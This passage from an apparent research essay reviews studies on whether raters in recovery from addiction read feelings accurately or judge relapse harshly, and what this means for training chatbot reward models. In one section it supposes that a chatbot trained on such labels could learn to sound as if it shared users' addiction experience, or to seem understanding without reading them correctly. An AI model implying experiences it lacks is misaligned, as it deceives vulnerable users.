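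The objection has limits. The researchers chose these posts because experience ought to change how people read them, so any large effect of recruitment on average ratings had a good chance of appearing here. But the choice between the plan and the question depends on the conversation. Raters in recovery and other raters might each choose the plan 60% of the time but choose it for different people.

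## Do people who have been through it read others' feelings more accurately?

Finding out which raters choose the plan for the right people requires knowing what those people felt. Psychologists have run a simpler version of this check since about 1990. One person talks on video about something difficult, then rates their own feelings. Other people watch the video and guess the ratings. Empathic accuracy is how close their guesses come, regardless of how much they care about the speaker.

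### Scoring a guess

Suppose the person who relapsed rates five emotions from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much), and two raters read the message and guess the ratings. The numbers are invented.

| Emotion | Person who relapsed | Rater who never had a drinking problem | Rater six years sober |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Disappointment | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Sadness | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Anger | 3 | 1 | 3 |
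| Fear | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Total error | | 6 | 8 |

The total error adds up the distances between each guess $g_k$ and the person's own rating $t_k$, ignoring whether the guess was too high or too low:

$$\text{error} = \sum_k |g_k - t_k|$$

The sober rater got sadness and anger exactly right but scored worse overall, mainly because they overestimated fear. Perhaps they were projecting the fear they remembered from their own relapses. If most people are frightened after a relapse, a rater who assumes fear will usually be right, even though the assumption was wrong for this person.

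Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2009), in *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy*, scored accuracy differently, by correlating raters' guesses with the speaker's own ratings. Raters score well on this measure if their guesses rise and fall with the speaker's feelings, even if every guess is two points too high. The researchers also varied whether raters could see the speaker, hear the speaker, or both. Accuracy depended most on what raters heard, especially the words. This makes it a little safer to apply research on videos to text chats, where words are nearly all a rater has.

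Strangers find it hard to read people's feelings from written messages. Li and colleagues compared the labels authors gave their own posts with the majority verdict of three strangers who differed from the author in age group, gender or race. For at least half of the posts, the verdict matched none of the author's own labels. Three strangers who shared all those traits did better, though still not well. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports similar mismatches in customer-service chats, where some customers felt annoyed while writing messages that outside raters read as neutral. So raters with lived experience have plenty of room to improve on the usual labels.

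The writer's own label can be wrong too. In Li and colleagues' study, some writers labeled their own posts neutral although the posts were full of emotional language.

### New mothers watching new mothers

Sara Hodges and colleagues at the University of Oregon ran an early direct test in 2010. They filmed 20 women who had recently had their first baby. Sixty other women then watched and responded to the recordings. Twenty were new mothers, 20 were pregnant for the first time, and 20 had never been mothers.

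The closer a woman's experience was to that of the filmed mothers, the more concern she expressed. The filmed mothers later saw the responses and perceived more empathy in those from women with closer experience. But the three groups of viewers were about equally accurate at reading the mothers' feelings. The new mothers among the viewers also projected their own experience onto the filmed mothers.

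With 20 women in each group, a comparison can reliably detect only large gaps, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. It could have missed a moderate advantage or disadvantage for the mothers.

A later study with the same recordings helps explain why having a baby might add so little to accuracy. Right after being filmed, each mother had watched her interview and reported what she had been thinking at particular moments. In *Reading Between the Minds*, Lewis, Hodges and colleagues stopped the recordings at those moments and asked 161 students to guess what the mother had been thinking. Coders rated how closely each guess matched the thought she had reported, and the ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

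The students' guesses scored about 24 on average. The guesses still scored about 20 when the researchers paired them at random with a different thought from the same mother, and about 17 when the thought came from a different mother. Most of the students' accuracy therefore came from knowing what new mothers tend to think, and little of it from noticing what a particular mother was thinking at that moment.

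This kind of general knowledge works best for typical thoughts. According to the researchers' statistical model, a typical guess about a typical thought would score about 35, compared with 18 for an unusual guess. For an unusual thought, the typical guess would score only slightly higher, at 25 compared with 21. For example, one mother felt sad, "as if the pre-baby me has been lost", which coders considered uncharacteristic of new mothers.

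Someone in recovery probably has a better idea than most people of what a relapse usually feels like, particularly after hearing hundreds of accounts at meetings. A rater who knows only their own relapse has just one case to go on. Even a rater who has heard many accounts will probably be less accurate about a person who feels something unusual, such as relief that the effort of staying sober is over.

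Lewis and colleagues also estimated that differences between the students who were guessing accounted for only 7% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between the thoughts they were guessing accounted for 19%. Most of the rest was unexplained. A group of undergraduates probably includes few parents, so raters could differ more in a pool that mixes people with and without the relevant experience. Still, given these figures, finding raters who are good at reading everybody seems unlikely.

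### Four studies that found a disadvantage

In *Different faces of empathy*, Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020) expected people to read a speaker's feelings more accurately if they had been through something similar. They recruited about 800 US crowd workers for four studies and showed them videos of young women describing real events, including a cheating partner, a fight with a parent, a parent's illness and trouble with an internship. The workers rated how strongly each woman had felt each of ten emotions, from 0 to 6, and how familiar they were with that kind of experience. Most were told to imagine either how the speaker felt or how they would feel in her place, but some in the last two studies got no such instruction.

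In all four studies, people with more similar experience were less accurate. The effects below are in standard deviations, so an effect of −0.45 means that a person one standard deviation higher on similar experience was 0.45 standard deviations less accurate.

| Study | People | Effect of similar experience | Where the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 207 | −0.45 | Only when imagining the speaker's feelings |
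| 2 | 201 | −0.49 | Only when imagining the speaker's feelings |
| 3 | 207 | −0.43 | With any instruction or none |
| 4 | 187 | −0.32 | With any instruction or none |

The researchers preregistered the last two studies, publishing their predictions and planned analysis in advance. Their estimate across all four studies is −0.37 (95% confidence interval −0.49 to −0.26).

The difference is small in practice. The total error across the ten emotions averaged between 16 and 19 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. An effect of −0.37 therefore adds nearly two points of error, or about a fifth of a point per emotion on a seven-point scale. A developer would hardly notice this in a single label, but a bias of that size shared by many labelers could still matter over thousands of labels.

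The result contradicts what most people believe. Israelashvili and colleagues asked participants in the last two studies to predict the result, and 77% and 81% said that people with similar experience would be more accurate.

Study 4 suggests part of the explanation. After each video, participants reported how they felt. Those with more similar experience felt more distressed, and distressed viewers were less accurate. Distress accounted for −0.19 of the total effect of −0.32. Participants with more similar experience also felt more concern for the speaker, which went with slightly better accuracy (+0.06). Neither feeling explained the remaining −0.19. Perhaps viewers who are busy with their own bad memories have less attention left for the person on screen. But the researchers measured distress without manipulating it, so they can't be sure it caused the errors.

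Another possible explanation is that some people favour high numbers on any scale. They would report more similar experience and more distress, and might also overrate the speaker's emotions, which would make experience seem to reduce accuracy when it didn't. The main analysis averaged each person's scores over the videos, so it compared people with one another. Evidence that the same person does worse on the story they have lived through than on the others would be more convincing. But a rating habit doesn't easily explain why the effect disappeared in the first two studies when people imagined themselves in the situation.

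One part of Study 2 avoids this problem because the researchers controlled the order in which participants made two ratings. Half rated how they would feel in the speaker's place before rating how she felt, and the other half did the reverse. Those who rated themselves first were less accurate, with an average error of 19.8 points against 18.5. Elicitation may reduce accuracy in the same way, since it also has raters think about themselves first.

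### A listener who misses the details

*Experience similarity, mindful awareness, and accurate interpersonal understanding* comes closest to an independent replication. Its main analysis covers 72 women aged 18 to 25, who watched one young woman tell an emotional story from her life. They watched it again while moving a slider to show how she felt from second to second, then retold the story as if it were their own. The 31 women who had been through something similar tracked her feelings less accurately than the 41 who hadn't (p = .023). They also recalled about three fewer of the 66 facts in the story (p = .042).

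Coders checked the retellings against a list, so a habit of choosing high numbers can't explain the missing facts. A rater who makes the same kind of mistake might read "relapsed after eight months", think of their own relapse, and skim past the line about the person being alone with a small child.

The researchers also asked the women how much they usually notice what is happening in the present moment, which psychologists call mindfulness. More mindful listeners were more accurate, but only if they had no similar experience. Among the least mindful women, a similar past made no difference to accuracy. If that holds up, hiring attentive people with lived experience won't be enough to prevent the problem, because they may focus on their own memories.

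This is thin evidence, from a study that wasn't preregistered. The study used a single story, so anything else that set the 31 women apart could have produced the gap. No published study seems to have tried and failed to replicate the disadvantage, but studies that find no effect often go unpublished.

### When having felt it helps

Some evidence does suggest that having felt an emotion helps people recognise it. *Associations between Feeling and Judging the Emotions of Happiness and Fear*, a large study of the general population, reports that people who had felt only very weak fear in their own lives were worse at recognising fear in faces. The same was true of happiness. But raters may not need to have felt the emotion for the same reason as the speaker. Most have been ashamed or frightened at some time, whether or not they have had a drinking problem. Craving may be different, because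 many people have never felt anything close to it.

Experience can also make people surer without making them much more accurate. In *The Tromso Infant Faces Database (TIF)*, people who had cared for infants found neutral and sad expressions slightly clearer than non-parents did. They were no more accurate overall, although parents of young children were better at recognizing sadness. In *Do Histories of Painful Life Experiences Affect the Expression of Empathy*, Yaghoubi Jami, Han and colleagues (2021) showed 33 students photographs of strangers in pain. The 18 who had lost someone close rated their ability to imagine the situation of people in emotional pain higher than the others did. Nobody knew what the strangers had felt, so the study could not test whether the students' confidence was justified.

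Raters also don't find out when they have misread someone, because they are labelling stored conversations. A peer supporter who tells someone "you must be terrified" may hear that the person is actually furious, and can learn from it. The mindfulness paper cites research suggesting that people seldom correct this kind of self-centred error unless somebody points it out. A person might therefore learn to read others well through years of peer support, but probably not through years of labelling.

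Whether the experience is over may also matter. Hofelich Mohr, Kross and Preston (2016), in *Devil in the Details*, showed 63 young women interviews with 14 seriously ill hospital patients and asked them to sort the patients into groups by how they came across. Women with past or current depression sorted the distressed patients into more groups. Women with past depression were also more willing to help distressed patients they saw as similar to themselves. But women with more symptoms at the time felt less empathy and offered less help.

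The finer sorting is the most interesting result for labelling, because a rater who can tell hopelessness from exhaustion could write more useful labels. The patients never confirmed those distinctions, though, so some may have been imaginary. The result for current symptoms also complicates the hot–cold empathy gap. Under that theory, someone in distress now should understand it best, but the women with current symptoms showed less empathy.

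### From break-ups to relapse

Most of the events in Israelashvili and colleagues' videos were milder than addiction or crisis, so the disadvantage could be larger for a rater in recovery. A memory of an overdose could be far more distracting than a memory of an internship, and much more distressing.

It could also mean the opposite, because experience adds more where outsiders know very little, as it did for the Chicago experts who could read gang signs. Nearly everyone knows something about cheating partners and difficult parents from friends or films, so viewers without first-hand experience could draw on that knowledge. Fewer people know what it is like to want a drink after eight months without one. Nobody has compared the two effects in people with a history of addiction, and it isn't obvious which would be bigger.

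A less serious objection is that the first two studies let participants count something that had happened to somebody they knew, so a mother could count her son's repeated relapses. The disadvantage remained in the last two studies, which asked only about first-hand experience.

Having been through the same kind of event is a crude measure of shared experience. Hofelich Mohr and colleagues compare two women who would both tick "divorced", a childless young woman who ends a short marriage amicably and a stay-at-home mother whose husband leaves after 15 years and an affair. Two people who have relapsed may also have little in common if one drank for a weekend and the other lost a job and a marriage. Israelashvili and colleagues measured how familiar the situation was, but did not ask whether it had felt the same. A rater whose experience matched the recipient's might do better, but a developer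 can't identify such raters in advance without knowing what the recipient felt.

Rating emotions is also a different task from judging a reply. The sober rater in the worked example badly overestimated fear but might still know that a list of instructions is no use during a craving. None of these experiments tested that kind of knowledge about what helps. But misreading a feeling can lead a rater to choose the wrong reply. Someone who thinks the person is terrified may prefer a soothing reply, when the person is mostly disappointed and would rather hear that eight months still count.

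The case for recruiting people with lived experience is weak if the job is only to name the emotion in a message. Li and colleagues found that AI models, which have no past experience of their own, matched the writers' own labels better than strangers did, scoring 0.40 against 0.32 for the strangers most similar to the writer. Human raters from the writer's demographic group did as well as the models or better on grief and sadness, so people may still be better at recognizing the emotions that matter most in these conversations. But those raters had not necessarily experienced grief themselves.

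### Feeling understood and being understood

The mothers whom Hodges and colleagues filmed perceived more empathy from women who were no better at knowing their thoughts. People can therefore feel better understood by someone who doesn't read them more accurately, and a developer has to decide whether its labels should measure how understood people feel or how accurately they are read.

A person who feels understood may keep talking long enough to say whether they are safe, but feeling understood doesn't guarantee that the reply was based on a correct reading of their feelings. For example, "You must feel that everything is ruined" could comfort someone who had not felt that until they read it. A reward model trained only on which replies feel understanding cannot separate replies based on a correct reading from those that only make the person feel understood.

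A developer could ask raters separately what the person probably feels and whether the reply would make that person feel understood. People with lived experience seem no better at the first judgement and may be worse. They are more likely to be better at the second, but the evidence for this is indirect. The new mothers gave responses that felt more empathic to the women who received them, but they were not asked to pick the more empathic of two responses, as raters are, and someone can be good at responding with empathy without being good at judging other people's responses.

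That suggests people with lived experience could instead write the example replies that developers train systems to imitate, which is closer to what the new mothers did well. A peer supporter could write the reply to the relapse message instead of choosing between two written by someone else.

Some of what they do well may not transfer to a machine, however. In Hodges and colleagues' study, greater disclosure also went with greater perceived empathy. When a peer supporter says "I went back out too, after a year", the words comfort partly because they are true. They would be false if a chatbot said them. If raters with lived experience reward replies that sound as though the writer has had the same experience, the system will learn to sound that way, and the person who relapsed may feel understood by a system that has never experienced addiction.

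## Do people who have recovered judge those still struggling more harshly?

A rater can read a person's feelings correctly and still think less of them for taking a drink. People in recovery have a particular reason to do so, since they stayed sober when it was hard and may expect others to manage it too. Ruttan and colleagues tested this idea more generally in five studies of how people who got through something judge someone who fails at it. None of the studies concerned addiction.

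### Judging someone who gave up

The first study recruited 54 people from the Chicago area who had signed up for a polar plunge, a jump into icy water. The researchers randomly assigned some to answer questions in the heated waiting room before jumping and others to answer within a week afterwards. Everyone read about Pat, who badly wants to take the plunge, waits in the cold in swimming trunks, and goes home without jumping. People who had already jumped felt more contempt for Pat than those who had not (2.98 compared with 1.90, on a scale from 1 to 7) and less compassion.

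They may have learned that the water wasn't so bad. To check this, the researchers asked students to judge an employee who became too tired to finish an exhausting 20-minute test of memory for nine-digit numbers. Some students judged the employee straight after taking the same test, some a week after taking it, and some without taking it. The first two groups knew equally well how hard the test was, but the students who judged a week later were the harshest of the three groups, and those who were still tired were the kindest.

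For the third study, which examined a real hardship, the researchers recruited 227 Americans online who were unemployed, had once been unemployed, or had never been out of work. Participants read about a man who applies for job after job without success, then accepts a friend's offer to sell small quantities of illegal drugs. In the fourth study, 323 people read about a new boy at a high school whose classmates tease him daily and throw a half-eaten apple at him. In one version, he loses control and injures several students, including bystanders. In another, he is hurt but carries on. In a third, he commits the same violence, but out of grief for a dead sibling.

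This table gives the average ratings by the rater's own experience of the cold water, the test, unemployment or bullying. The compassion scale runs from 1 to 7 and the competence scale from 0 to 100.

| Person judged | Rating | Never | Past | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pat, who didn't jump | Compassion | 4.60 | 3.54 | – |
| Employee who gave up on the test | Competence | 47.4 | 41.9 | 54.3 |
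| Unemployed man who sold drugs | Compassion | 4.78 | 4.36 | 5.15 |
| Bullied boy who lashed out | Compassion | 5.43 | 4.89 | – |
| Bullied boy who carried on | Compassion | 5.68 | 5.98 | – |
| Grieving boy who lashed out | Compassion | 4.05 | 4.15 | – |

Former victims of bullying judged a bullied boy who lashed out more harshly than other people did, and a bullied boy who carried on slightly more kindly. They judged the grieving boy much as other people did, so they were not simply stricter about violence or giving up in general.

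In the fifth study, 99 of 112 people predicted that the boy who lashed out would get a more lenient punishment from a teacher who had overcome bullying than from one who had never experienced it. Former victims were just as likely as the rest to choose the teacher who had overcome bullying, and 42 of 45 did. A developer who hires people in recovery expecting them to be gentle with someone who relapses is making the same prediction.

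### Forgetting the pain and remembering the success

Ruttan and colleagues sum up the harsh reaction as "Why can't you do it too?" and attribute it to how people remember their own ordeals. Someone who has been through a divorce knows that it was miserable but can't recreate the feeling, which is the hot–cold empathy gap applied to one's own past. They also remember that they got through it. Together, these memories make the ordeal seem easier than it was, so someone else who can't cope with a divorce looks weak.

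The unemployment study gives this explanation some support. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that unemployment is difficult to overcome. The formerly unemployed averaged 4.60, the never unemployed 5.01 and the currently unemployed 5.48, the same order as for compassion. This belief statistically accounted for part of the formerly unemployed group's lower compassion. But the estimate was barely distinguishable from zero (0.07, 95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.196), and the researchers measured the belief without trying to change it, so the study can't establish that the belief caused the difference.

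The formerly unemployed may also have been right about their own case. They had all found work, so the group probably included many people for whom this was easier than average. Ruttan and colleagues accept that people who have been through something are often correct about what is possible, as when a veteran of the polar plunge tells beginners that they will manage. The same selection happens in recovery. A rater six years sober who believes a person can pour the bottle away at two in the morning may once have done so, while people who couldn't are less likely to be six years sober. The rater's only mistake is to assume that the person who wrote the message could do it as easily.

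### The size of the difference

People who had been through the experience felt less compassion than people who never had, but the difference was moderate at most. It was about 0.65 standard deviations in the plunge study, 0.44 in the bullying study and 0.30 in the unemployment study. The last two differences are about half a point on the seven-point scale.

The plunge study probably overstates the gap. The people in its comparison group were minutes away from jumping into icy water themselves, and some must have been nervous, which would have made Pat's decision easy to understand. A rater who has never had a drinking problem doesn't have a similar experience to help them understand someone who does.

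The next two studies have a different weakness. Ruttan and colleagues compared people who had been through the event with the other two groups combined, and the people still going through it raised the combined average. A developer choosing between raters in recovery and ordinary raters needs a comparison between people with past experience and people with none. Based on the published averages and spreads, that comparison gives a p-value of about .07 for compassion in the unemployment study and, if the three groups were equal in size, about .12 for competence in the memory study. Neither would normally count as significant.

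The bullying study made the narrower comparison directly, with results close to the usual significance threshold of .05. Former victims felt significantly less compassion for the boy who lashed out (p = .033), but their lower general opinion of him just missed significance (p = .054). They had a significantly higher opinion of the boy who carried on (p = .027), but their greater compassion for him was not significant (p = .099). Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because all the differences run in the predicted direction across four quite different ordeals, though the size of the effect is much less certain.

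Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The closest later work, *If I Could Do It, So Can They* (Koo, Piff and Shariff, 2022), is about wealth. It surveyed two groups of well-off Americans, 479 people and then 553 with higher incomes. People who had become rich rated improving one's position in the United States as less difficult than people born rich did (2.85 against 3.30 on a five-point scale in the first survey, 2.86 against 3.13 in the second). Those who thought it less difficult also tended to feel less empathy for the poor. The public expected the reverse, as in the bullying study. When two rich people were described as equally hard-working, the public expected the one from a working-class family to feel more empathy for the poor.

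These studies were all preregistered and were larger than those by Ruttan and colleagues, which makes the link between past success and perceived ease more believable. They provide less evidence about hardship, because Koo and colleagues counted anyone who had grown up middle class or below as having become rich, and many of these people may never have been poor.

They also ran an experiment in which 492 people imagined being a senior vice president at a family-owned company. Those who imagined working their way up rated rising there as much less difficult than those who imagined starting at the top (3.17 against 4.89 out of 7), and people who thought rising was easier tended to feel less empathy for a colleague who had never been promoted. The first group may have reasonably concluded that the company rewarded effort, since it had rewarded theirs in the scenario. *The influence of class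 mobility on pain empathy among the wealthy* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined the same question in China using brain recordings, but its 39 student participants were also only playing the part of people who had risen from poverty.

### Does suffering make people kinder?

A larger body of research, however, suggests that people who have been through hardship are more compassionate. Ruttan and colleagues themselves cite studies in which people who had acne when young felt more for a teenager with acne, and people who were abused as children said they would be more likely to step in if they saw a child being abused. *Epidemiology of compassion* (Addiss, Richards and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 82 studies of factors associated with compassion. Past adversity or stressful events were associated with more compassion in 9 of 13 tests.

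Most of this evidence is self-reported. About 87% of the studies that Addiss and colleagues reviewed used self-reports, and many asked about hypothetical people in need. People who have suffered may believe that it made them kinder, as nearly everyone in the fifth study would have predicted, without treating others any differently.

Lim and DeSteno (2016), in *Suffering and Compassion*, also measured behaviour. They asked 224 online workers about illness, violence, bereavement and other hardships, and found that those with more severe histories described themselves as more compassionate (a correlation of 0.36). More compassionate people also gave more of their pay to the Red Cross. The researchers then brought 51 students into a laboratory, where each overheard an actor posing as another participant. He said that he felt ill and had a doctor's appointment within the hour, but agreed to stay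 for 45 minutes of tedious work. The students could take over some of the work or leave by another exit, and 16 helped. Those with more severe past adversity again described themselves as more compassionate, and more compassionate students felt more for the man and spent longer helping him.

The sick man was coping. He asked once whether he could reschedule, then carried on with the job. In the bullying study, people with past experience were also kinder to the boy who carried on. Both sets of results could therefore be correct if experience makes people warmer towards those who are coping and colder towards those who are not.

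This is a plausible way to reconcile them, but it rests mainly on the bullying study, the only one here that varied whether the person coped. The two lines of research also differ in which hardships they counted. Lim and DeSteno counted hardship of any kind, and probably few of their students had been through the sick man's exact situation. Ruttan and colleagues looked at people who had been through the same hardship they were judging, which gives a rater a success of their own to compare with. A woman who has lost a parent and survived a serious illness has suffered a lot, but that gives her no reason to think staying sober is manageable.

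Whether the failure harms other people may also matter. The unemployed man broke the law and the bullied boy injured bystanders, so people who had endured the same hardship without harming anyone may have resented hearing it offered as an excuse. That would explain why former victims were no harder on the grieving boy than other people were. A relapse mostly hurts the person who relapses, so it might provoke less of this resentment. But Pat and the tired employee harmed nobody, and people who had got through the same thing still judged them more harshly.

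It is also unclear whether the person in the relapse case is failing or coping. They drank tonight after eight months sober, but they also asked for help at two in the morning, which many people in their position would not do. On this theory, a rater who focuses on the drink would be harsher than average, and one who sees the message as a sign of effort would be kinder. The same rater could react either way on different days.

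### Craving, relapse and treatment

Addiction might produce an unusually strong version of this effect, because even people who know craving well underrate it when they aren't feeling it. Jarrett explains that in the buprenorphine experiment described earlier, the delayed extra dose would arrive when participants' next regular dose was overdue. All 13 could therefore expect to be craving by then, yet they valued the extra dose much less if they had just had a regular one. People who were craving valued the extra dose at $75 if it was available immediately and $60 if it was delayed.

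If a person who takes a heroin substitute every few days can't remember how much craving matters, someone six years sober is unlikely to remember it either. The Stanford Center on Longevity describes the memory of the pain of craving as fleeting, and notes that smokers tend to predict that they will smoke less in future and are generally wrong. But the buprenorphine experiment had only 13 participants and measured how much a dose was worth to them. It didn't measure what they thought of somebody who had relapsed, and people who undervalue their own future craving don't necessarily blame others for giving in to it.

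Recovering from addiction also differs from the polar plunge because most people don't succeed the first time. The memory study included no one who had tried the test and given up, whereas a rater who is six years sober may have relapsed four times before that and remember failing as well as succeeding. The bullying study gives a faint sign that remembering failure helps, because former victims who had fought back themselves seemed somewhat more sympathetic to the boy who lashed out. But only 46 people across all three versions of the story had fought back, too few for Ruttan and colleagues to draw a conclusion. They also warn that people tend to remember their past conduct as better than it was, so over the years a rater may come to remember four relapses as steps towards recovery.

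Raters in recovery also bring beliefs about treatment, which can look just like harshness in their labels. In many twelve-step groups, a member who drinks starts counting sober days again from zero. Someone used to that custom might object to the line "one night does not cancel eight months", because in their group a night of drinking does reset the count. They would not necessarily be unkind to someone who relapsed, since the same groups make a point of welcoming people back.

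Medication divides people in recovery more sharply. Narcotics Anonymous describes itself as a programme of complete abstinence, and some of its groups ask members who take methadone or buprenorphine not to speak at meetings. A person who recovered there might give a low rating to a reply that suggests asking a doctor about either drug, while someone who has been stable on methadone for ten years would probably rate it highly. Peer workers at a needle exchange practise harm reduction, which means making drug use less dangerous for people who haven't stopped. They might favour a reply that tells someone not to use alone, but a rater committed to abstinence might read it as permission to use drugs.

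Developers should use written rules to settle only some of these disagreements. Methadone and buprenorphine reduce deaths among people addicted to opioids, so a rater who penalises any mention of them is making a medical mistake, which a written rule can prevent. A rule can't settle whether a reply should encourage someone to stop drinking completely or to drink less, because that depends partly on what the person wants.

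### Which labels would shift

In the relapse case, a recovered rater who has forgotten how strong craving is would tend to choose the plan over the question. The plan's instructions are reasonable if pouring a bottle away is merely unpleasant, but much less so if it is nearly impossible. The rater may also see the acknowledgement that tonight sounds awful as indulgent.

A rough calculation shows how far this could tilt the choice. Suppose that raters pick the plan whenever their compassion for the person falls below a certain level, that compassion follows a bell curve, and that raters who have never had a drinking problem split evenly. If recovered raters feel less compassion by 0.30 standard deviations, as in the unemployment study, the share of them who pick the plan is

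$$\Phi(0.30) \approx 0.62$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With the bullying study's gap of 0.44, the share would be 67%. Both are larger than the 60% tilt that, in an earlier invented example, training turned into a chatbot that offered the plan 88% of the time.

This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that compassion alone determines the choice. Ruttan and colleagues measured how people felt about someone who failed and, in the memory study, whether they would rehire the employee. They did not measure what people would want that person to be told. A man who sponsors newcomers in Alcoholics Anonymous may privately think that a relapse was avoidable but know from experience that saying so to the person who relapsed does no good. If so, he would choose the question, and his harsh opinion would not affect the reward model.

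Harsh judgment may affect scores for single replies more than choices between two. A rater who thinks the person had no good reason to drink could give "anyone would find tonight hard" a low score for making excuses. A rater who remembers stopping as manageable will also tend to give too low a figure when asked how likely the person is to keep drinking tonight. A developer who uses such labels to decide when a chatbot should check on safety would then set the threshold wrongly.

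Labels that depend on what a reply contains, such as whether it asks if the person is safe or gives the right crisis line number, should hardly change.

The more worrying distortion would appear across conversations. Suppose a second person writes that they wanted a drink all evening and went to a meeting instead. In the bullying study, people who had never been bullied felt 0.25 points less compassion for the boy who lashed out than for the one who carried on, while former victims felt 1.09 points less. If raters in recovery respond to drinking similarly, they will reward warm replies to the person who went to the meeting and brisker ones to the person who relapsed. A chatbot trained on their labels would then be kindest to the people who need it least. The average warmth of its replies would not reveal this, because the warmer and brisker replies partly cancel out.

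A developer can test for this problem by writing pairs of messages that differ only in whether the person drank. Each rater sees one message from every pair, and both versions come with the same two candidate replies. If the choices of raters in recovery differ between the two versions much more than other raters' choices do, the pattern is present. It may not be bias, since someone who has just been drinking may need a different reply. Asking people who have recently relapsed which reply they would have wanted would help to tell bias from sound judgement.

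### Current, recent and distant experience

People still in the middle of the experience would be the most lenient raters, based on Ruttan and colleagues' evidence. People who were unemployed at the time felt the most compassion for the man who sold drugs, and the students who were still tired thought best of the employee. But part of this leniency may be self-interest, because an unemployed person who excuses the man is also excusing their own difficulties. For the same reason, a person who is drinking again might favour replies that make light of a relapse.

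Other evidence suggests that people in current difficulty have less attention for others. Lim and DeSteno found that the more recent people's hardships were, the less concern for others they reported (a correlation of −0.19) and the less they tried to see things from another person's point of view (−0.18). In Hofelich Mohr and colleagues' study, women with current symptoms of depression offered less help to distressed hospital patients. These results may differ from those for unemployed people because the unemployed were judging a man in their own situation, whereas Lim and DeSteno asked about people in general. Labelling is also riskier for raters who are still unwell.

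The advantage of being in the hot state can vanish very quickly, so recruiting people whose experience is recent may not be a good compromise. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crossing the Line* reports that, in the torture experiments mentioned earlier, people who had taken an arm out of ice water ten minutes before judged the pain of extreme cold much as people who had only touched warm water did. In the memory study, after a week, students were harsher than those who had never taken the test.

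There is little sign that people keep getting harsher in the years after they recover. Ruttan and colleagues asked formerly unemployed people how long ago they had been out of work, and found no significant link between the time elapsed and their compassion. The group had roughly 84 people, so the study could have missed a modest link. On this limited evidence, raters who are one year and six years sober may be equally prone to the bias, and a developer would gain little by requiring recent recovery.

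But recovery from addiction is less clear-cut than getting out of icy water, because someone three months sober may still move between craving and calm within a day. A developer could ask raters at the start of each session how strong their cravings are, then use the answers to check whether craving affects their choices and to identify people who should stop for the day.

How the experience ended may matter more than when. Ruttan and colleagues predict that people whose distress eased gradually will be harsher than those who suffered right up to the end, because a mild ending makes the whole episode seem milder in memory. If they are right, someone who came off heroin slowly with medication could judge a relapse more severely than someone who stopped abruptly and spent a week in withdrawal. Nobody has tested this. Recruiters can more easily ask whether a rater has ever relapsed, and the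 rule suggested earlier for the relapse case, "has gone back to drinking after at least a month sober", would already select people who have.

Ruttan and colleagues suggest two remedies, also untested. People could write down their views while they are still going through the experience and reread them later, or they could give their own history less weight. For example, a counsellor who has overcome addiction could consider how many patients relapse before judging one who has. A developer could apply the second remedy by showing raters typical relapse rates before they start.

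That advice conflicts with elicitation, in which raters focus on their own past. Describing how they got sober reminds raters that they managed it, and may make them quicker to ask why the person in the conversation can't. Asking about a night when they drank again would at least remind them of failing.

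## What the work does to the raters

Asking raters to remember a night when they drank again may make them fairer judges of a relapse, but it also makes the job harder on them. Even without such prompts, raters spend hours reading about suicide, relapse and abuse. For a rater six years sober, some of these conversations will closely resemble the worst part of their own life.

Raters can't help the people whose messages they read. A friend who got a message about a relapse at two in the morning could ring back, but a rater reads it weeks or months later, chooses between a reply that offers a plan and one that asks a question, and opens the next conversation without learning whether the person was safe.

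No published study seems to have followed raters with lived experience through weeks of labelling to see how it affects them. Munir and colleagues report that several of their raters disclosed discrimination or religious hostility during the elicitation interview, and they describe this emotional labour as a burden on workers. They tried to reduce it by keeping the interview short and not pressing people on sensitive subjects, although raters who gave very short answers were still asked for a specific memory. They didn't measure how the raters felt afterwards.

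The closest evidence is about content moderators and peer workers (peer supporters in paid roles). Content moderators read or watch distressing material all day, but employers don't usually hire them for their lived experience of distress, addiction or crisis. Peer workers have that experience, but they meet the people they support and can help them.

### Content moderators and data workers

Content moderators decide whether flagged posts may stay online. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 of them, recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent about three hours a day on distressing material. On questionnaires, 26% scored above the usual cut-off for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48% above the cut-off for depression. Unwanted memories of the material had come back to them an average of 13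 times in the previous two weeks.

These figures are alarming, but the survey had no comparison group. A second, much smaller study compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support and didn't expect to see anything distressing. Everyone filled in questionnaires, and trained interviewers also made clinical diagnoses.

| Measure | Moderators (19) | Data labelling and tech support (26) |
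|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42% | 31% |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 11% | 38% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 1 person | 0 |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 3 people | 0 |
| Major depression in the past, by interview | 11 people | 7 people |

Five moderators scored above the cutoff for PTSD on the questionnaires, but the interviewers diagnosed only one. The 26% in the international survey is therefore probably too high as well. Nearly a third of the comparison group also scored as depressed, so a high rate among moderators doesn't prove that the material caused it.

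Gauthier and colleagues emphasise that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but only three of the 19 moderators had one, compared with none of the 26 other participants. The published p-value is .04, while an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about .07. The interviewers also rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as slightly more severe, at an average of 5.6 out of 80 against 0.04. This comparison looks uneven because the interviewers apparently rated symptoms only in people whose work had exposed them to traumatic material. That included all 19 moderators but only one of the other participants, and the remaining 25 were counted as having no symptoms.

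Eleven of the 19 moderators had been through major depression at some time. Many moderators therefore already have lived experience of the conditions that a developer might recruit for. Nobody assessed these 19 before they took the job, so the study can't show whether the depression came before the work.

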